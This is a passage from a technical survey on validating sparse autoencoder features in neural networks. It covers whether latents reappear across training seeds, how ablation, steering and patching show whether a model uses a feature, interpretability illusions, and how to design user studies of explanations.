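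Another test, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading attribute, such as gender when it should predict profession. At the standard setting, which deletes ten latents, the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test deleted 500 latents, SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). A third test measures whether deleting latents harms the detection of one class more than related classes. At its standard setting, scores had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

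Synthetic data with known answers cannot be used to check automated interpretability scores because the synthetic activity has no accompanying text to describe. Random baselines are still the main control for these scores.

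## Whether features reappear when training is repeated

Researchers can compare an SAE's latents with the features they put into synthetic data, but they have no such list for a real model. They can instead retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights, or on a different sample of data, and count how many features from the first run have a counterpart in the second. A feature that appears in only one run is harder to present as part of the studied model, because a different seed or sample would have led the researchers to describe something else.

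### Matching two sets of features

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore pair them by direction. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the first SAE and $\mathbf{d}'_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ in the second, the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity:

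$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

The share of latents that reappear is the share of pairs whose similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{Shared}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{i : \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi^*(i)}\big) \ge \tau\big\}$$

Suppose that SAEs A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
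|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2, but only one can be matched to it. The best assignment pairs A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total similarity of 2.10, compared with 2.00 if the two are swapped. Two of the three latents reappear at a threshold of 0.7, one at 0.9, and all three at 0.3. Without the one-to-one rule, all three would also pass at 0.7, because A2 and A3 could both match B2.

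The threshold matters just as much for real SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one pair trained on the language model Qwen3-8B, 73% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. No single threshold suits every model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes and treated latents as versions of one another above a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

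A match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. In a small model such as Pythia 160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.15. The share of features that match falls as the dictionary grows, even though a larger dictionary offers more candidates. This is probably because a larger SAE has more ways to divide up the same activity.

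### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then matched latents between the two SAEs twice, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

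Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, which suggests that many of the unmatched latents were missing from the other SAE rather than slightly different there.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia 160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in stability, so the average for a whole SAE is weak evidence about any particular latent.

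Overlap also depended on the type of SAE. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and the related Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Comparing GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7. They used only decoder directions and did not require one-to-one matches, but Paulo and Belrose report that the one-to-one rule made little difference in their data. The design and size of the SAEs probably explain more of the gap.

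For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. A researcher could therefore report better stability just by training a smaller SAE, even though it would leave out more of what the model represents.

Many unstable latents were still easy to describe. Latents that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but some that appeared in only one scored well too. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

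The test works only if the training runs start from different seeds. In the extreme case, two SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random values would have identical directions without having learned any of them. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another group was able to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

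### Good reconstruction before stable features

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activity from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and matched each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B. "Same counterpart" is the share of BatchTopK latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings agree, at any similarity. In the last two columns, both cosines must also reach 0.7.

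| Training tokens | Same counterpart, BatchTopK | Shared at 0.7, BatchTopK | Shared at 0.7, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The SAEs' reconstructions had almost stopped improving by then. The reference BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.007 higher on average at 5 million tokens and 0.002 higher at 50 million, on a scale where 1 means a reconstruction fully preserves the language model's predictions. Automated interpretability scores at 50 million tokens did not differ significantly from those of the reference SAEs. Someone who judged these SAEs by the usual scores would have stopped training while most latents still differed from the reference latents.

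A latent and its agreed counterpart may have entirely different meanings if their similarity is only moderate. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first latent's description was about medical topics such as cancer, while the second's was about mathematical expressions, code and lists. In a pair above 0.8, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives and adverbs. These are single examples, but they are a reason to distrust low similarity thresholds.

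The results do not include a second reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens with another seed, so it is unclear how high the shares could go. The published examples also suggest that the SAEs started from the same random values, in which case the shares would probably be lower with different seeds. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely among 16,384 or more latents with independent starting values.

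### Removing a feature and its match

Two latents can point the same way and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a researcher removes each one. Li used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn an image into a list of vectors, and trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings. Removing a latent subtracts everything it adds at one layer, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the resulting change in the output and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ is the change from removing the latent's match in another SAE, the error is

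$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

with both sums over the same held-out images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two changes is no more than half the size of the first.

Li first ran two sanity checks on altered copies of each SAE. In one copy, Li reordered the latents and rescaled their weights without changing any latent's contribution. All 640 pairs in each setting passed, as they should. In the other copy, every latent kept its decoder direction but received another latent's encoder weights. None of the 640 pairs passed, whereas matching by decoder direction alone would have given this copy a perfect score.

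Each setting then had 2,560 pairs from separately trained SAEs:

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random, frozen directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents. The passes are therefore good evidence of real agreement between runs. But high similarity did not guarantee a pass, since 208 of the 512 close matches in layer 6 of DINOv2 failed. Dictionary size also mattered. In an earlier trial on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 70% at half that size.

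Li also tried to find out whether latents that pass the removal test keep their meaning, by naming latents using photographs in which people had outlined everyday objects. Li gave a latent an object's name if at least half of its activation fell on that object in two separate sets of images. More than nine in ten sampled latents received no name in any setting. Among the few pairs where both latents had a name, the names nearly always agreed, even for pairs that had failed the removal test. Li therefore could not use the names to determine whether passing latents keep their meaning. The experiment shows that some latents have reproducible effects, but not what those latents represent.

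### Why equally good solutions can differ

Researchers met the same problem earlier in work on disentangled representations, in which each number the model learns should correspond to one property of an image, such as an object's size or colour. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models with six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. They used images whose true properties were known, so they could score how well each model separated those properties.

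On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. A run with a bad setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably predict which runs had gone well.

Locatello and colleagues also proved that data alone cannot settle which properties are the true ones. Suppose that size $u$ and brightness $v$ vary independently, each following the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

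$$a = \frac{u + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{u - v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The quantities $a$ and $b$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A model that uses them can generate the same images, although changing $a$ changes both size and brightness. By the theorem, there are infinitely many such alternatives, and the same holds for other distributions. Learning can still succeed if the method favours the right kind of solution for the data, but the result then depends on what the method favours as well as on the data.

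Ghosh and colleagues give a related theorem for SAEs. With enough data, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of a dataset will learn the same features as one trained on all of it, if several conditions hold. One condition, which is disputed for real models, is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

### An unstable feature can be valid

Leask and colleagues use an example to show how two different sets of latents can both be right. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. Both reconstruct everything, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the SAE with nine latents.

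Matching works poorly in this case because a tiny change in the threshold can reverse the result. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of equal length, "blue square" has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each. All six of the small SAE's latents can therefore be matched to one of the nine at a threshold of 0.70, but none can at 0.71.

Leask and colleagues also found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the latent directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of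 the variation in the directions, so the latents are not simply sums of these parts.

Their evidence mostly concerns SAEs of different sizes, so applying it to different seeds is an extrapolation. Li tested one version of the idea, that another SAE might have split a latent into several, by removing up to eight of that SAE's latents together, or a weighted sum of all of them. At most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weakly matched pairs in each setting passed. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures, but other decompositions could still be valid. For example, another SAE might represent "blue square" with separate "blue" and "square" latents. Removing both would also change blue circles and red squares, so it could not reproduce the removal of "blue square".

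Ghosh and colleagues summarise another 2026 study, by Gerasimov and colleagues, as finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction but lie within groups of directions that do reappear. If this is right, a researcher could reasonably claim that the model represents something in that region, but not that a particular latent is the correct description of it. A latent's failure to reappear is strong evidence against calling it *the* feature the model uses, but much weaker evidence that it is an artefact.

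### A stable feature can be a stable mistake

Retraining with a new seed keeps the method the same, so any preference built into the method will reappear every time. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, demonstrated the effect of such preferences with additive models. They used different algorithms to train models on records of defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. Three models had similar accuracy, but one showed almost no effect of race and the other two showed a clear effect. Length of stay made no difference to predicted risk in one model and greatly increased it in another.

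The model without a race effect came from an algorithm that improves the most informative variable at each step, so it tends to ignore weaker ones. Chang, Tan and colleagues warn that such a model can capture a racial pattern through variables correlated with race. Training with more random seeds would probably not have revealed this, because the algorithm has the same tendency in every run. Similarly, an SAE's sparsity penalty could produce a "blue square" latent in every run, even if the studied model handles colour and shape separately.

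Repeating training with a different algorithm is a harder test, but an artefact of the data can pass it too. Chang, Tan and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from measurements that included how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Two algorithms found a sharp drop in risk where this measurement was exactly 332. Hospitals often do not take it for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. The drop was in the data, so a third algorithm, which could only draw smooth curves, was wrong to miss it. But the drop reflected which patients had been measured rather than any effect of oxygen on them.

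The "Stark" latent that Heap and colleagues found in a language model with random weights might well reappear with every seed too. Repeating the matching on such a model would show how much stability to expect when the model has learned nothing.

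## Whether the model uses the feature

A feature can be coherent, match a label and reappear in every training run without affecting what the model does. Nearly all the checks so far are based on when a feature is active, which does not show that later layers use it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes the difference easy to see. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them with fixed weights:

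$$\mathbf{h} = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The value $h_1$ always equals the input, so it would pass any test based on activity. But its weight is zero, so it never affects the output. $h_3$ holds the same number and does affect the output, so nobody could tell the two apart by looking at activations alone. Distinguishing them takes an intervention, which means changing a feature's value inside the model and observing what happens to the output.

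### Three ways to edit a feature

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the model's activity at some point, $\mathbf{v}$ the feature's direction with length 1, and $p = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ the amount of the feature present. Ablation removes the feature:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - p\,\mathbf{v}$$

For an SAE latent, the researcher subtracts the latent's activation times its decoder direction. Steering adds a chosen amount $\alpha$ of the feature, whatever the input:

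$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Patching takes the feature's value from another input. The researcher runs the model on inputs A and B, then repeats the run on B with A's value in place:

$$\mathbf{h}'_B = \mathbf{h}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

If the output is a weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}'$ changes it by $\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})$, so a researcher can predict the change before running anything. The table gives the predictions for the tiny network when $x = 1$, where the unedited output is 1.

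| Value edited | Output after ablation | Output after steering by 1 | Output after patching from $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Ablation and patching both identify $h_3$ as the value that the network uses. Steering $h_2$ has the largest effect, even though $h_2$ is zero for every input and so contributes nothing. Successful steering shows that the output can respond to a direction, but not that the model normally relies on it.

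Similar predictions are possible near the end of a language model. Apart from a normalisation step, the model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activity with a vector for that token. Suppose an apostrophe latent has an activation of 4 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for "s". Removing the latent should lower the logit for "s" by 2, which divides the odds of "s" against an unaffected token by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. A very different result would mean the researcher had misunderstood the latent's effect. Later layers transform edits made in earlier ones, so for those edits researchers usually predict only which answers should change and which should not.

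### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns predictions of this kind into a benchmark. Suppose a researcher believes that a feature represents a city's continent. The researcher gives the language model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the prompt "People in Paris speak", the same edit should leave the answer as "French".

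The Cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute to the other entity's value. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Huang, Wu and colleagues applied the test to Llama2-7B using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, generally keeping only facts the model already got right. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and used a linear classifier to pick the latents that best predicted each attribute. For comparison, they trained directions to pass the test, using the answers that would be correct after each edit.

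| What the researchers patched | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's whole representation of the entity | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions trained to change the target attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions also trained to preserve the others | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE result is weaker than it looks. If the model answers every unedited prompt correctly, an edit that does nothing scores 100% on Iso and at least 0% on Cause, for an average of at least 50%. In these experiments, editing more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so similar averages can hide quite different behaviour. Researchers should therefore report the two scores separately.

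A low score may also reflect the model rather than the method. All five supervised methods struggled to separate a city's country from its language, although language and continent were separable. A high score is also limited evidence, since some of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs scored as well as fully trained ones on a test of this kind.

### What activates a feature and what it changes

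One might expect amplifying a latent described as "the Golden Gate Bridge" to make a model write about the bridge. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of expectation at four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, then steered the model while it followed ordinary instructions.

A language model judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($r$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

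$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is zero if any part of it is zero, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" scores zero even though it expresses the concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text.

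| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is a simple baseline whose direction is the model's average activity on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. It beat the SAE latents on both tests, and prompting did far better at steering.

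The last two rows are the most direct evidence of whether a model uses a feature. Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A latent that fires on the right text does not necessarily make the model produce that kind of text.

The model may still use a latent that has a low steering score, because a latent can affect one specific prediction without being able to shape a whole answer. Wu, Arora and colleagues also blame the published descriptions, which often concern single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) support this explanation. When they used supervision to select and label the latents, SAEs came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. Many of the original failures may therefore have come from choosing the wrong latent or mislabeling it.

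Arad and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use two scores to separate latents that steer well from those that don't. They compare a latent's direction with the model's output vectors to find the tokens it should promote. The input score measures how well the latent's activations match those tokens, and the output score measures how well the tokens match the latent's effect on the text the model generates. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The study covers only single latents in Gemma 2 models, so combinations of latents may behave differently.

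A complete description may therefore need to cover both when a latent fires and how it affects the output. For example, a latent might fire on the word "Supreme" and make "Court" more likely as the next word. The description "the word 'Supreme'" would predict when it fires, and "names of courts" would predict its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) tests descriptions against both inputs and outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that descriptions used for steering should draw on a feature's effects and not just its top-activating examples. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

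Choosing latents by statistics has the same weakness as choosing them by description. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it.

### Effects that do not come from the feature's normal role

An edit can put the model in a state that no input would produce. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out that this is true of most possible edits. Steering can easily cause this because the researcher chooses its strength. In AxBench, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction with every method. Patching is safer because the feature's value comes from a real input, but no input may produce that value together with the model's other activations.

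Ablation can also miss features the model uses. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which normally inactive components take over when researchers remove another component. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer, and these backups restore 1.5 after its removal. The measured effect is only 0.5, a quarter of the feature's normal contribution. The same information may also be present elsewhere in the model. A small effect is therefore weaker evidence against a feature than a large, specific effect is for it.

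SAEs add an error of their own. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction of the activity $\mathbf{x}$, then $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is everything the SAE failed to capture. A researcher who removes latent $i$ from the reconstruction and gives the result to the model changes the activity by

$$(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - c_i\mathbf{f}_i) - \mathbf{x} = -c_i\mathbf{f}_i - \mathbf{e}$$

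The edit removes both the latent and the reconstruction error. If accuracy falls by 10 points after the edit, but an unedited reconstruction already lowers it by 8, the latent may account for only about 2. Huang, Wu and colleagues warn that larger reconstruction errors make the SAE's results less faithful to the model, while the other methods they compared have almost no such error. Adding the error $\mathbf{e}$ back after the edit avoids most of the problem, although $\mathbf{e}$ may contain part of the same concept.

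### Dormant pathways

Patching can give a false positive even when the output changes exactly as predicted. In the tiny network, consider a direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally:

$$\mathbf{v} = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\,0\right)$$

Patching this direction from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $0\cdot3 + 2\cdot2 + 1\cdot1 = 5$, the same as after patching $h_3$. Ablating the direction gives 0, as does ablating $h_3$. Yet the unedited network sends no information through $h_1$ or $h_2$. The patch works because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs and $h_2$ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ causally disconnected and $h_2$ dormant, and describe the result as an interpretability illusion.

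They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says John gave some milk to someone, the model can fill in "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier research had traced how the model does this. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, first signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the original pair. This happens in layers 7 and 8, and heads in later layers use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block that processes each token separately, seemed to contribute very little.

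Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output as intended. They ran the search in the MLP and in the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the logits of the correct and incorrect names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the patch.

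| What the researchers patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activity there | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name-copying heads do not read. The MLP direction lost most of its effect in the equivalent test, and patching the entire MLP slightly helped the model give the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction cannot show that the MLP learned the feature.

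Such directions may be common. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the MLP's internal activity have no effect on its output, so the search can draw on a lot of disconnected activity. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagree. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and argue that these directions reflect how networks really distribute information. They consider removing the disconnected part a bad test because it would also reject $h_3$. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which cannot affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the second part alone changes the output by only 20% as much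 as the original patch, giving 1.8 instead of 5.

This calculation depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace that the second part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. The output is then 5 again. But the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test can separate good directions from bad ones.

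In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They note that a patch can remove half of a tiny gap with no practical effect, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average gap in this experiment was 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. Removing 47% of it would reduce the odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, which is a considerable change even if the model usually still predicts the correct name.

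Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, so the direction might only insert one particular answer. The experiment with names avoids this problem because it tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues accept that the mixed direction in the tiny network looks as genuine as $h_3$ if one rotates the axes. They also accept that an MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between communicating components, and the result with random weights supports this view. Whatever one calls the effect, a successful patch does not by itself show that a model normally uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend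 searching in the residual stream and adding tests that do not rely only on the final output.

### Explanations that appear to reproduce the output

Some methods explain an image classifier's prediction as a set of learned concepts, each weighted by importance. A common way to test such an explanation is to delete the most important concepts first and check whether the classifier gets worse. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) consider this test unreliable in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may disturb other concepts, and may leave the classifier in a state where it behaves unpredictably.

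The alternative is a surrogate, a separate calculation that predicts the classifier's output from the explanation. A complex surrogate can predict the output accurately even when the explanation is poor. One surrogate uses the concepts to rebuild the classifier's internal activity, then runs the rest of the original classifier. Another trains an additional network with about a million parameters. Neither uses the importance weights, although users see them as part of the explanation.

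Kumar and Ahuja replace these surrogates with a weighted sum. If $c_{ik}$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, the predicted logit is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}$$

They convert these logits to probabilities $\hat p_i$ and compare them with the classifier's own probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$$

An error of 0 means that the probabilities are identical, and 1 means that they do not overlap at all.

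One check assigned random importance weights to an otherwise perfect explanation. The explanation still scored as perfectly faithful with the surrogate that rebuilds the activity, while the error of the weighted sum rose from 0 to 0.862. When the concepts were random too, one version of the trained surrogate matched the classifier's top class 98% of the time, compared with 9% for the perfect explanation. These results are good evidence against the older surrogates but weaker support for the new one, because the "perfect" explanation was the classifier's last layer, which is itself a weighted sum.

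Kumar and Ahuja tested seven explanation methods on an object classifier. An SAE did best, with an error of 0.195. Another method, CRAFT, matched the top class 91% of the time, but its error of 0.878 was almost the same as the 0.883 for random concepts. Matching the top class is therefore weak evidence that an explanation accounts for the whole output.

The new measure applies only to the final layer. In earlier layers, the path from a feature to the output is nonlinear, so a weighted sum cannot represent it. Those layers still require interventions with controls, despite the problems with deletion.

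### Controls for an intervention

Any sufficiently large edit may change the output, so researchers should compare a feature with random directions. They should apply each random edit at the same place and give it the same length as the real edit. If $k$ of $n$ random edits have an effect at least as large as the feature's, the probability of such a result for a direction that is no different from random is about

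$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 99 random directions and none that match the feature, this is 0.01.

Random directions are often a weak baseline, since a model may barely respond to most of them. A stricter comparison uses other learned features that fire about as often and as strongly, preferably in the same texts, but have different descriptions. If removing a "punctuation" feature lowers the probability of "verdict" as much as removing a "law" feature does, the effect doesn't support the name "law".

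Researchers also need to measure effects on behaviour that the feature should not influence, as RAVEL does with other attributes and AxBench does with relevance and fluency. Ablating a latent by subtracting its contribution changes nothing where the latent is inactive, so texts where it is inactive cannot reveal side effects. For a fair test, researchers need to use texts where the latent is active and measure predictions unrelated to its description.

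Finally, before making the edit, researchers should record which outputs they expect to change, in which direction, by roughly how much, and what result would count against the description. Repeating an edit doesn't replace this step, because an effect can recur across SAEs, as some did in Li's removal tests, without anyone knowing what it means. A model scores tens of thousands of possible tokens, so after almost any edit, someone who searches the list of tokens that rose will find a few that seem to fit the description. One safeguard is to give a colleague the token lists for five edited latents and ask which list belongs to a given description. Guessing would be right only 20% of the time.

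## What a user study should measure

Interventions can show that a model uses a feature, but only a study with people can show whether the feature helps anyone. Before running one, the researcher must decide what participants should be able to do, because "understanding" a feature covers at least seven outcomes, and a person can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
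| Recognising where a feature is active | Mark the place in a new image or text | Match with the measured activation, compared with guessing |
| Naming it in agreement with others | Describe the feature in a few words | Similarity between independent descriptions |
| Predicting the model's output | Say what the model will answer on a new input | Share correct, minus the share correct without the explanation |
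| Predicting the effect of a change | Say how the output will change after an edit to the input or the feature | The same difference |
| Detecting a model error | Say whether a given prediction is right | Share of wrong predictions flagged, minus share of right ones flagged |
| Completing a real task | Do the job that the feature is meant to help with | Success, errors or time, with and without the feature |
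| Matching confidence to accuracy | State how likely each answer is to be right | Average stated probability minus the share correct |

A user study needs to measure only the outcomes that match the paper's claim. If a paper claims that people can recognise a feature, a marking task is enough. If it claims that the feature makes a model safer to use, participants have to catch errors or do the actual job.

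### Passing a recognition test by elimination

In Borowski and colleagues' two-choice task, participants see some photographs that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs activates it more strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the weakly activating photographs show corn and so does one of the new ones, the other is probably the answer.

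To test this, they took two networks from an earlier comparison by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control experiment | 62 | 46 |
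| Score with uninformative photographs | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score in the earlier study | 83% | 80% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

Both control scores are significantly above 50%, and they differ from each other. ResNet-50 has the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32 exceeds its own control score by more, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

The reversal depends on how one adjusts for the baseline. If each margin is divided by the largest possible margin over the baseline, the results are nearly equal, at 23/40 ≈ 0.58 for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 ≈ 0.57 for ViT-B/32. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the raw scores of different models are not comparable, but only weak evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

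### Pointing at a feature and naming it

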